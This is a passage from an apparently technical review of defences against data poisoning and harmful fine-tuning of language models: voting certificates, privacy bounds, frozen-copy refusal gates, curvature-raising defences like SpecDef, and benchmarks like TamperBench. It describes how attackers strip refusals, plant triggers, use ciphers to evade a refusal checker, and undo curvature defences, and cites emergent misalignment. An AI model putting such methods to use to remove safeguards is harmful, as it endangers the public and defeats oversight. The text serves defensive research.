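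Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also include the final test in the optimisation problem, so the solution gives the worst possible attack and an exact limit on its damage. They did this for small linear models. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, so the running time can increase very rapidly as models grow, and the usual training loss for language models can't be written exactly in this form.

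### Does less movement mean less damage?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps each and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Two large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with one seed.

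The models mostly learned the task before they became misaligned. For each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these versions had learned 93% of the coding task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that version came at step 8 with both seeds. They couldn't access intermediate versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

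The stability bounds are consistent with these results, since both changes reduce the sum of the step sizes. But the results come from a few runs and concern general misalignment, not refusal. A version counted as safe if 720 scored answers showed no significant difference, so a small difference could have been missed. The safe stopping point also varied a lot. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a provider couldn't choose it in advance.

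The insecure code also wasn't chosen to do its damage quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 removed most refusals within four steps, so a rule to stop at step 8 would have come too late. Stopping early can also leave hidden damage. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

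## Can a vote among separately trained models certify a refusal?

The stability bounds depend on constants that nobody knows for a full-size language model, such as how sharply its loss curves. A vote avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about how hostile data changes a model. In Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, the provider splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. The proof assumes that one hostile example gives the attacker complete control of its shard's vote. But each example goes into only one shard, so k hostile examples control at most k votes.

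Suppose the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. The attacker does the most damage by moving votes from the leader to the runner-up, and each move narrows the gap by two. After k moves the gap is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the leader stays ahead if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

The rule for breaking ties must be fixed in advance. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and break ties in favor of the lowest number. If the leader would win a tie, a gap of 2k votes is enough.

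The argument fails if one example can affect several shards. Levine and Feizi therefore choose each example's shard from its content alone (for images, they add up the pixel values). If the provider assigned examples by their position in a file, one insertion at the top could move all the others and change every shard. An altered example can leave one shard and enter another, so it can change two votes.

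To protect refusals, the provider would start every shard's model from the same safety-trained weights. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes the usual assumption that a secret trigger in a request fails on models trained on clean data.

### Twenty votes on the first token

Suppose 20 such models receive a harmful request. For the first token of the answer, 17 vote for "I", two for "Sorry" and one for "Sure".

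If any change of winner counts as a successful attack, the gap that matters is 15, so the certified radius is 7. Seven hostile examples can reduce the lead to 10 votes against 9, and an eighth can make "Sorry" win by 10 to 9. The tie rule makes no difference here because the gap is odd. With a 16–2–2 split, seven hostile examples could produce a 9–9 tie, so the radius would be 7 if "I" wins ties and 6 otherwise.

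Switching from "I" to "Sorry" does no harm, though. Targeted Partition Aggregation, which Ghitu and Wicker introduced in February 2026, calculates how many changes would make one particular token win. In the 17–2–1 split, eight changes tie "Sure" with "I" at nine votes each, and a ninth puts "Sure" ahead by 10 to 8. The radius against "Sure" is therefore 8 if "I" wins ties and 7 if "Sure" does. Ghitu and Wicker call this the radius for validity, and they call the 7 for any change the radius for stability.

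Validity helps much more when the safe votes are divided. Suppose eight models vote for "I", seven for "Sorry", five for "As" and none for "Sure". One hostile example can change the winner, so the winning opening can't be certified against even one. But to break validity, "Sure" has to overtake all three safe openings. The algorithm finds the fewest changes needed by moving votes to "Sure" from the leader until it is level with second place, then from both until they are level with third, and so on. Five changes produce a four-way tie, and a sixth makes "Sure" win.

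The calculation also has a compact form. If ties go against the target, m changes are enough exactly when

Σ max(0, V_c − (v_t + m − 1)) ≤ m,

where v_t is the target's starting number of votes and the sum runs over every other token c. The radius is one less than the smallest such m.

The formula printed in Ghitu and Wicker's paper gives too large an answer when some models already vote for the target. For a target with two votes in the 17–2–1 split, it gives 10, although eight changes are enough, because it adds the target's two starting votes to the number of changes. Subtracting those two votes corrects the answer. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the reported radii are too large.

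### From one token to a whole answer

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so changing the first token can change everything that follows. In Ghitu and Wicker's sequential method, all the models receive the same text so far, vote on the next token, and continue from the winner. If the first five tokens are certified against k changes, an attacker making up to k changes can't alter them, so the vote on the sixth can be certified too. The radius of the whole answer is the smallest radius of any token in it.

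For a particular harmful string, the method gives the models the beginning of the string and calculates how many changes would make the string's next token win the vote. It repeats this at each position and again takes the smallest radius. This is more cautious than necessary, because an attacker who wants that exact string must win the vote at every position, so blocking any one token is enough to block the string.

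Voting token by token is slow, because every model must wait for all the others before continuing. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let the models vote on whole phrases of, say, five tokens. The same proof applies, with phrases in place of tokens, but models that agree on the substance may split their votes over the wording. Suppose seven of 20 models write "I cannot help with that", six write "I can't help with that", five write "Sorry, I can't help" and two begin a harmful answer with the same phrase. Four hostile examples are enough to make the harmful phrase win. If all 18 refusing models had used the same wording, an attacker would have needed nine.

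In tests with five-token phrases on two models, certificates were often stronger for later phrases than for earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker attribute this to the models settling into stock refusals, especially when each has little training data. This creates a conflict for providers, because the refusals tailored to each request in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* left models somewhat safer after fine-tuning, but they would split the votes and so be harder to certify than stock refusals.

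### Preference training with 20 shards

Ghitu and Wicker tested these certificates on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. They split it into 20 shards and trained three small models on each with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training. Their targets were the collection's helpful but potentially unsafe answers. The table gives the share of test prompts with a certificate for the first token.

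| Guarantee for the first token | OLMo 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot change, k = 1 | 94.6% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Cannot change, k = 5 | 70.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Cannot change, k = 9 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Cannot change, k = 9, with run-off | 62.0% | 42.4% | 53.9% |
| Cannot become the target, k = 5 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Cannot become the target, k = 7 | 82.6% | 65.6% | 72.6% |
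| Cannot become the target, k = 9 | 54.8% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| Cannot become the target, k = 9, collective | 99.0% | 95.5% | 92.6% |

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote, in which every model chooses whichever of the top two answers it scores higher. Models that had backed a third answer now count too, which usually widens the gap between them. The proof has to cover more kinds of attack, because an attacker can also try to change which two answers reach the second round.

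Longer answers are much harder to protect from any change. Under the plain vote, the certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens at k = 1 and half a token or less at k = 9. With the run-off, it averaged about eight tokens at k = 1. The target strings did better, with a certified horizon that averaged 20 to 25 tokens at k = 1 and 8 to 9 tokens at k = 9.

A certificate against one fixed string is a weak safety guarantee, because a paraphrase of a particular unsafe answer from HH-RLHF would serve an attacker just as well. Certifying the first token isn't enough either. Much of the refusal depends on that token, as the experiments on shallow safety training showed, but "I" can begin both "I cannot help" and "I can explain how".

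The models also sampled their tokens at temperatures of 0.15 and 0.25. This kind of proof requires each vote to depend only on the data and the prompt, so a provider that samples has to fix the random seeds as well.

These certificates cover hostile examples in the preference data, so they don't limit what a later fine-tuning run can do to the refusals.

### One attack on many requests

The per-prompt figures allow for a different set of hostile examples for each prompt. A real attacker has to choose one set for all the prompts, and the shards that matter for one prompt may not matter for another. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this with a collective certificate, which uses an optimisation program to find the largest number of test predictions that k changes could alter at once. The remaining predictions make up the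 certified share, although the certificate doesn't identify them in advance.

Ghitu and Wicker adapted this to targeted attacks, with 100 prompts at a time. They consider a conversation in which the user asks "Are you sure?" and the attack succeeds only if the model repeats the harmful answer. The collective certificate does not protect against an attacker who cares about a single request, because even with 99 of 100 prompts certified, the attacker can choose the remaining one. A collective figure is suitable for limiting the compliance rate, however, because that rate averages over many requests to one set of trained models.

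The reported collective figures at k = 9 look too high. Gemma's per-prompt figure at k = 7 is 65.6%, so corrupting the right seven shards is enough to break about 34% of prompts. Counting the possible vote splits shows that corrupting nine of the 20 shards at random breaks each of those prompts more than half the time. A random choice of nine therefore breaks at least 17% of all prompts on average, and some choice of nine must break at least that many. Gemma's collective figure should be no higher than about 83%, but the table lists 95.5%. The same argument gives limits of about 91% for OLMo and 86% for Qwen, against reported figures of 99.0% and 92.6%.

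Differences between the test prompts are unlikely to explain gaps of this size. When Ghitu and Wicker applied the collective method to changes of any kind, it barely altered the figures at k = 9: OLMo's rose from 45.5% to 46.3%, while Gemma's and Qwen's fell slightly. Chen and colleagues also found that the method's advantage shrinks as the attack grows. On bank-marketing data with 20 shards, it reduced the number of predictions open to attack by 30% for one change but by only 5% for five. In Ghitu and Wicker's targeted test on OLMo, the reduction at k = 9 is 98%.

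An error in the optimisation program may be responsible. As printed, the program treats models that don't yet vote for the target as impossible to corrupt, which is the reverse of what the proof describes. If the code has the same error, the certificates are inflated. Until someone recomputes them, the per-prompt range of 26% to 55% is safer to quote for nine hostile examples.

### Tool calls with 500 shards

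Ghitu and Wicker's larger test is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They took 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools and divided them into 500 shards of 100. On each shard, they used supervised fine-tuning to train a small adapter for the instruction-trained model OLMo 2 1B. An attack succeeded if it replaced the ensemble's tool call with any other valid call.

The median radius was 249, almost the maximum for 500 shards, so nearly all 500 models voted for the same call on a typical request. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as resistance to poisoning of 0.5% of the dataset. That holds for added examples, but a radius of 249 covers only 124 altered examples.

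The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The paper gives no accuracy for one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the test doesn't show how much splitting the data lowered accuracy. The certificate also protects wrong answers. When most of the models call the wrong tool, a large radius means only that an attacker can't easily change the result.

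Each answer from an ensemble of 500 models requires 500 times the computation of an answer from one model. One model answered in 0.3 seconds, while 500 models run one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds. With enough hardware, running them in parallel cuts the delay to about 0.3 seconds but doesn't reduce the total computation. Training takes comparatively little computation because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Ghitu and Wicker say that an agent system with 500 shards can be trained and deployed on one GPU in under two hours.

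They also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so all the models could share the computation in the first 13. This was up to 5.9 times faster, which would bring 150 seconds down to about 25. But accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO, but they never compare the two on the same task. The supervised test used 500 shards, an instruction-trained model and a choice among 150 tools, while the DPO tests used 20 shards and open-ended conversation. Any of these differences could explain the supervised test's stronger certificates.

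In a separate experiment, they attacked the DPO models with a method from Fu and colleagues (2024), which altered about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger question would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack raised the rate of such mentions by up to 48.9 percentage points in a single model, but by at most 5.7 points in the ensemble of 20. No certificate covers this attack, because it puts hostile examples in practically every shard. The ensemble may have resisted the attack better because each model saw only a twentieth of the hostile examples, which would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that their number matters more than their share. But each model also trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, so it may have learned less from all its data, including the hostile examples.

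### Why the radius stops at half the shards

An attacker who controls more than half the votes decides the result. An ordinary vote among 20 models therefore can't have a radius above 10, even if they all agree. A larger radius needs more shards, which leaves less data for each model.

Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, 50 shards gave 70.2% accuracy, and half the test images were certified against nine insertions or removals (the median radius). With 250 shards, accuracy was 55.7% and the median radius fell to five because the weaker models disagreed more. With 1,000 shards, accuracy was 44.5%, so fewer than half the images could be both correct and certified. On handwritten digits, which are easier to classify, each of 3,000 models was right only about half the time, but their vote was right for 93.4% of digits and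 had a median radius of 509.

Later methods get stronger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each example but limits how many votes that example can affect. Rezaei and colleagues sometimes got better certificates than Finite Aggregation by using the run-off, with about one thirty-second as much training. But there may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n hostile ones. If so, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

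Fine-tuning has an advantage here because the models don't start from nothing. Levine and Feizi saw a similar benefit when they assumed that the attacker could change only the labels, which let all the models share features learned from the full set of images. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, accuracy was 89.0% and the median radius was 392 changed labels. Models fine-tuned on separate shards can likewise all start from the same safety-trained model, which can already refuse. In the tool-calling test, 100 examples per shard were enough to improve substantially on the starting model.

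### Voting on whether to refuse

The problems with wording and meaning both come from voting on text. A provider could instead let each model write a complete answer, have a fixed judge label it as compliance or refusal, and comply only if at least q of the models did. Suppose v models would comply with a harmful request after training on the clean data. With k hostile examples, at most v + k would comply, so the system still refuses if v + k < q. The guarantee then covers the judge's label rather than a string of tokens, and differently worded refusals no longer split the vote.

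It also gets past the limit of half the shards, at a price. Suppose all 20 models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones when their data is clean:

| Models that must comply (q) | Hostile examples needed to unlock a harmful request | Hostile examples needed to block a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 |

A provider that fears harmful compliance more than lost service could choose a high q. It would still need a safe way to write the answer once enough models agree to comply, because one corrupted model could give a harmful answer to a harmless request.

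The resulting limit on the compliance rate depends on whether the models fail on the same requests. Take 20 models, q = 11, and suppose each complies with 7.6% of harmful requests, the rate that Zhang, He and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary training on maths problems. (Models trained on small shards might do better or worse.)

| Hostile examples | Limit if the models fail independently | Limit if they all fail on the same requests |
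|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| 9 | 45.6% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 7.6% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

Independent failures are better than shared ones against small attacks, because the other models outvote each mistake, but worse against large attacks, because for most requests at least one clean model already votes to comply. Models that start from the same weights probably share many of their failures, so real limits should lie between the two columns. A provider could calculate them from the vote counts on a list of harmful requests. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for refusals after fine-tuning.

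### Hostile suppliers and the cost of many models

All these limits are stated as numbers of examples. A data supplier who corrupts 500 examples can reach all 20 shards if the provider assigns examples by content. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each supplier's data, so a hostile supplier controls only one teacher. The provider has to know who supplied each example. The method also assumes that more suppliers teach the desired skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

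Narang and colleagues combine probabilities instead of counting votes. Their simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This rule doesn't reliably protect a refusal. Suppose a clean teacher gives "I" a probability of 97% and "Sure" 0.3%, while a hostile teacher gives "I" 0.3% and "Sure" 99%. The lowest value is 0.3% for both tokens, so after rescaling they are equally likely.

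A second rule compares the teachers with the model they started from. It changes a token's probability only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. If the starting model gave "I" 98% and "Sure" 0.1%, the scores before rescaling are 97% for "I" and 0.3% for "Sure", the same as the clean teacher's. In general, each score before rescaling lies between the starting model's probability and the clean teacher's, whatever the other teachers do. One clean teacher is therefore enough to limit the damage at any single token, provided that it still refuses. However, a hostile supplier can stop the model from learning anything new.

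Narang and colleagues use the combined teachers to write new training answers and fine-tune a single student model on them, so that only one model has to run for each answer. In their experiments, the student kept nearly the same rates of wanted and unwanted behaviour.

A voting certificate doesn't automatically carry over to such a student, because one changed training answer could affect all its weights. It would carry over if the provider used a fixed list of prompts, trained the student deterministically, and had a certificate for every token of every new answer. The k hostile examples then couldn't change the student's training data, so they couldn't change the student. But in Ghitu and Wicker's preference tests, even the run-off certified only about eight tokens on average against one hostile example.

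## Does any bound hold when the attacker supplies all the data or runs the training?

A customer who uploads the whole dataset to a fine-tuning service controls every shard, so training a model on each shard and taking a vote cannot protect refusals. The bound from differential privacy loosens more gradually, with each hostile example. How much protection it still gives when every example is hostile depends on how much the provider wants the model to learn from the data.

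### Why useful learning weakens the bound

Suppose a fine-tuning procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy, with δ = 0. Given no data, it returns a model that succeeds at some useful task 1% of the time. Given n good examples, it returns a model that succeeds 90% of the time. The two datasets differ in n examples, so group privacy lets the average success rate grow by a factor of at most e^(nε). That gives

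90% ≤ e^(nε) · 1%, so ε ≥ ln(90)/n ≈ 4.5/n.

If 1,000 examples are enough to teach the task, ε must be at least 0.0045. If 100 are enough, it must be at least 0.045.

The same ε applies to refusal. With k hostile examples, the bound on compliance is e^(kε) times the clean run's rate p, so it can't be lower than

90^(k/n) · p.

This result follows from group privacy but is not a published theorem. It limits what a certificate can guarantee, and a real attack may do less damage than the bound allows. Under μ-GDP, raising a probability from 1% to 90% requires nμ to be at least 3.61, so the lowest possible bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.61k/n). The table gives the lowest bound for each rule.

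| Hostile examples (k) | ε rule, p = 1% | μ rule, p = 1% | ε rule, p = 0.1% | μ rule, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of n | 1.05% | 1.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 10% of n | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.16% | 0.32% |
| 50% of n | 9.5% | 30% | 0.95% | 9.9% |
| All of n | 90% | 90% | 9% | 70% |

The bound tightly limits what a contributor can do with a few examples, but it doesn't limit a customer who writes all n, because the formula applies equally to harmful compliance and any other task that n examples can teach. The 9% bound in the last row holds only if the procedure learns the useful task with the smallest ε that group privacy allows. At twice that ε, the bound is 810%, which gives no protection.

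Here n is the number of examples that suffice to teach the task, which may be far smaller than the dataset. If 100 examples are enough to teach a skill, the service has to accept an ε of 0.045 even when a customer uploads 50,000 examples.

The stability bounds have the same problem. In the example where the provider trained only the last layer, ten hostile examples could shift a score difference by at most 0.012, but an entirely hostile dataset could shift it by up to 6.

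The closest published result is *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, which covers every possible defence, not only private ones. Its evidence includes two theorems about telling data sources apart. Suppose two sources differ in only 1% of the examples they produce, and the right answer to some question depends on which source is real. A learner needs at least 90 clean examples before its chance of giving a particular answer can differ by 90 percentage points between the sources. But an attacker who changes 1% of the dataset on average can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other, and then no defence can recover the right answer.

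If the conjecture is right, real tasks need a larger ε than the minimum above. Take a task that the most efficient learner could pick up from 100 examples, and a private procedure that reaches 90% with 10,000. The conjecture implies that roughly 100 hostile changes can ruin the result. If ruin means a success rate of 1%, group privacy then requires an ε of about 0.045, a hundred times the 0.00045 that the first formula gives for n = 10,000. (The conjecture leaves a constant factor open, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

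Both arguments are about behaviour that the model has to learn from the uploaded data. Refusal doesn't have to be learned from that data, since the model could already refuse before the customer uploaded anything.

### A guarantee on refusal alone

A provider could try to bound only the effect of fine-tuning on refusal and let all other behaviour change. The certificate would then be E[c(A(D))] ≤ τ for every dataset D that the service accepts, and the bound would not depend on k.

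One simple design gives a bound that holds whatever data the customer uploads. The provider keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained model and lets it answer each request first. If the frozen copy refuses, the system refuses. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers. The system's compliance rate on any fixed list of requests therefore can't exceed the frozen copy's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen copy's rate was 1.5% on the 330 requests that Zhang, He and colleagues used.

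This guarantee holds only for requests that the frozen copy would refuse. A customer can train the model to understand requests in a cipher, which is meaningless text to the frozen copy and is therefore unlikely to trigger a refusal, or to give weapon instructions in reply to a harmless question. Checking the answers with a frozen model would catch some of these attacks, but not an answer in the same cipher. The design also preserves the frozen copy's mistakes, so if that copy refuses a toxicology lab's legitimate questions, the lab can't fix the problem by fine-tuning.

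Most researchers try to build the restriction into training. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies it to each prompt separately. Training minimises the task loss while requiring the probability of refusal to be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless one. If the first threshold were 95% and the constraint held for every harmful prompt and every dataset, the rate of compliance with harmful prompts could never exceed 5%.

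Hounie and colleagues' method enforces the constraint less strictly. It gives each training prompt its own penalty weight, which grows while the model violates that prompt's constraint. The theory behind it concerns how close such a procedure gets to solving the constrained problem, and it requires a strong enough penalty, though nobody knows in advance how strong that is. In practice, they take a few gradient steps where the theory calls for a full minimisation, and they can enforce the constraint only on prompts in the training sample. They also let the training procedure relax a constraint when meeting it would hurt performance on the main task too much. That is sensible for an honest customer with a few awkward prompts, but a hostile customer could choose data that make refusal hurt main-task performance. In their experiments with small models, the method reduced the worst violations,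 but they did not test hostile data.

*RefusalGuard* restricts the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It freezes the original weights and trains small edits to the activations. Before fine-tuning, it extracts a few directions associated with refusal from the safety-trained model, and it adds a penalty to the training loss for any edit along them. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.9% to 3.0% of requests on three tests, compared with 68% to 75% after ordinary adapter training. Llama's accuracy on maths problems was 67% with the method, compared with 76% with the ordinary adapter.

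Another column in the same results, which appears to give the share of answers that received the highest harmfulness score, is less favourable. It ranges from 21% to 35% for RefusalGuard and from 66% to 69% for the ordinary adapter. The RefusalGuard figures are hard to reconcile with the near-zero compliance rates, so those rates should be treated with some caution as a measure of how often the model did harm.

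RefusalGuard offers no bound, and its method has at least three gaps that a proof would have to close. The penalty is finite, so a strong enough pull from the task loss can outweigh it. Training applies the penalty only to the customer's own examples, so an edit could still weaken refusal on requests unlike any of them. Even an edit that completely avoided the refusal directions could affect refusal in later layers. The paper cites earlier work showing that orthogonal directions can still interact, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear directions in the weights that were specific to safety.

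None of these training methods comes with a proof that refusals survive every dataset. The frozen copy has such a proof, because fine-tuning on the customer's data does not change the part of the system that decides whether to refuse.

### How curvature limits the speed of an attack

Someone who has downloaded the weights can delete the frozen copy, turn off the noise and remove the penalty. They can also use as many hostile examples as they like, so counting examples no longer gives a useful bound. A developer might still bound the number of training steps needed to undo the refusals, but has to choose any such protection before release because they have no control afterwards.

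In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues connect that number to the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is much above 1/β, where β is the smoothness constant that also appears in the stability bounds. So if the loss curves sharply in even one direction, gradient descent has to take small steps in every direction.

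Suppose an attack has to move the weights in a direction where the curvature is 1, and the sharpest curvature in any direction, β, is 100. At a learning rate of 1/100, covering 90% of the distance takes about 230 steps. If β is 10,000, the learning rate has to fall to 1/10,000, and the same progress takes about 23,000 steps. Momentum helps the attacker because, for convex losses, the standard upper bound on the number of steps for the best momentum method grows only with √β, so a hundredfold increase in β raises the bound tenfold.

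A developer can raise the curvature without changing any answer. The two-weight model f(x) = w₂w₁x gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 1 as with 1,000 and 0.001, but the second pair has a curvature of about a million. Bakman and colleagues used this freedom to build models that fail after one step, while Rosati and colleagues use it to make training harder. Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's sharpest curvature is at least as large as a product that includes the largest singular value of one of its weight matrices (the most that matrix can stretch any input). The product also depends on how well the neighbouring matrices line up with that matrix, so the bound can be weak if they line up badly.

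The SpecDef method multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, even with α at a billion. Modifying a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

### What SpecDef guarantees

SpecDef guarantees that the model's answers stay the same and that the curvature is at least a chosen amount. The link from high curvature to slow training is less secure, because the standard formulas give a number of steps that is always enough for a loss with a given β, not the minimum that every attack needs. Rosati and colleagues therefore also rely on the practical observation that many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about one in a million. If the curvature makes every higher rate unstable, ordinary training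 can't succeed.

The claim covers only people who aren't trying to get around the defence, such as a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model with standard tools and would otherwise weaken the model's refusals by accident.

Their main experiment concerns knowledge, not refusals. They took models that earlier methods had made worse at answering questions about dangerous biology and trained them on relevant material until accuracy passed 60% or the model collapsed. They defined collapse as a doubling of the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text). The table gives the average number of steps over three runs.

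| Protection | Accuracy before the attack | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Below 60% at 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Below 60% at 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Below 60% at 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8% | Not tested | Below 60% at 510 | 126 |
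| SpecDef (α = 10,000), added to ELM | 20.4% | Collapsed by 10 | Collapsed by 10 | Collapsed by 10 |

RMU, RepNoise and TAR looked strong at the lowest learning rate but lasted fewer than 70 steps at the two higher ones, so an evaluation that used only the lowest rate would have been very misleading. The tens in the last row mean the opposite of the ten in the first, because the model in the last row had stopped working. Its accuracy was about 19%, worse than random guessing on four-choice questions.

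Refusals were harder to protect. When trained on harmful conversations at the lowest learning rate, Llama 3.1 8B without SpecDef passed a harmfulness score of 60% after 293 steps. With SpecDef at α = 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average, at a score of 67%, and not all of them had collapsed. A small α can speed up the attack because it enlarges the gradients without making training unstable. Even at α = 10,000, which had been enough in the biology experiment, some runs produced harmful models. At α = 1,000,000, every run collapsed within ten steps.

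SpecDef blocks harmless training as thoroughly as harmful training. It therefore fails the trainability condition from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, and a developer who wants others to adapt the model can't use it. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work might limit the effect to particular kinds of data.

### The cost of undoing it

The paper also proves that this approach can't stop an informed attacker. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/r) by making the model about r times larger. Doubling the size reduces a value of one million to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the value to 100. The developer can square M with almost no effort, but this only doubles the r an attacker needs to reach a given value.

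A companion theorem extends the limit to defences other than SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about the inputs and the other parts of the network, the only way to make the curvature arbitrarily high while keeping the model's answers the same is to change the weight matrices. Any defence that raises the curvature this way is therefore open to the same attack.

Rosati and colleagues tested how much more computing resources an attacker would need on a model with 360 million parameters. Ten steps of harmful training could undo the model's refusals. After they applied SpecDef to every layer, restoring fast training took about four times as many parameters for α = 100,000, six times as many for one million and ten times as many for ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might stop a hobbyist with one small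 graphics card, but the researchers acknowledge that it would not stop a company or a government.

Another strategy is to remove dangerous knowledge, which seems at first to avoid the problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the pretraining data so that an attacker would have less knowledge to restore. Their model resisted the attack longest among the earlier methods in the table, but the comparison is rough because it is a separate model, not a modified Llama.

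But removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist tampering either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a model that recovers a removed ability in a single gradient step, even though it scores zero on two measures of retained information, one about its training data and one about the labels it has supposedly forgotten. This is again because two models can compute the same function and respond differently to training. A proof of slow recovery needs some restriction on how the attacker trains, and a developer who has released the weights can't impose one.

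### Models trained to withstand attacks

Other researchers train the model against simulated attacks instead of seeking a proof. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the change in each weight. The developer then trains the original for 1,000 steps to answer safely both with its own weights and with those changes added. The method, PATCHER, repeats this cycle 15 times.

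The test attack ran for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. After the attack, Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 18.2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 56.0% for a copy with plain safety training. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 56.4% and 90.7%. The benefit depended on how closely the attack resembled the simulated ones. When the harmful examples came from one other collection, Qwen's rate was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for the copy with plain safety training.

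PATCHER's measured effect also depended on which model judged the answers. The headline reduction of about two thirds comes from a Qwen model's scores. Four other language models judged the same experiment, and their scores show PATCHER cutting AdvBench compliance by only about 30%. In one model's scores, for example, the rate fell from 29.2% to 20.5%.

The paper's two propositions bound the error in the gradient that the developer uses during defensive training, relative to the ideal gradient. Neither limits compliance after an attack. The proof that a training step helps holds only if this relative error is below 1. With the paper's learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,000 attack steps, the first term of the bound alone reaches 1 once the smoothness constant is 50. The propositions explain why a longer simulated attack should help, and in the experiments it does up to about 300 steps, after which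 the gains diminish.

Protection weakened when the attack used larger datasets or certain other learning rates and loss functions. Changing only the optimiser produced average compliance rates from 4.0% to 44.9%. An attacker who can try several settings will keep the one that works best, so 44.9% is the relevant figure.

In *TamperBench*, the successor to SafeTuneBed, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful attack settings. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst result was above 0.74. The version protected by TAR scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but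 TAR had already reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 45% to 18% before any attack.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and data that were 2% harmful. Booster, another method that simulates attacks in advance, cut Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when Hossain and colleagues tuned it for this attack. Against the full-strength attack, models scored at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller search with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83.

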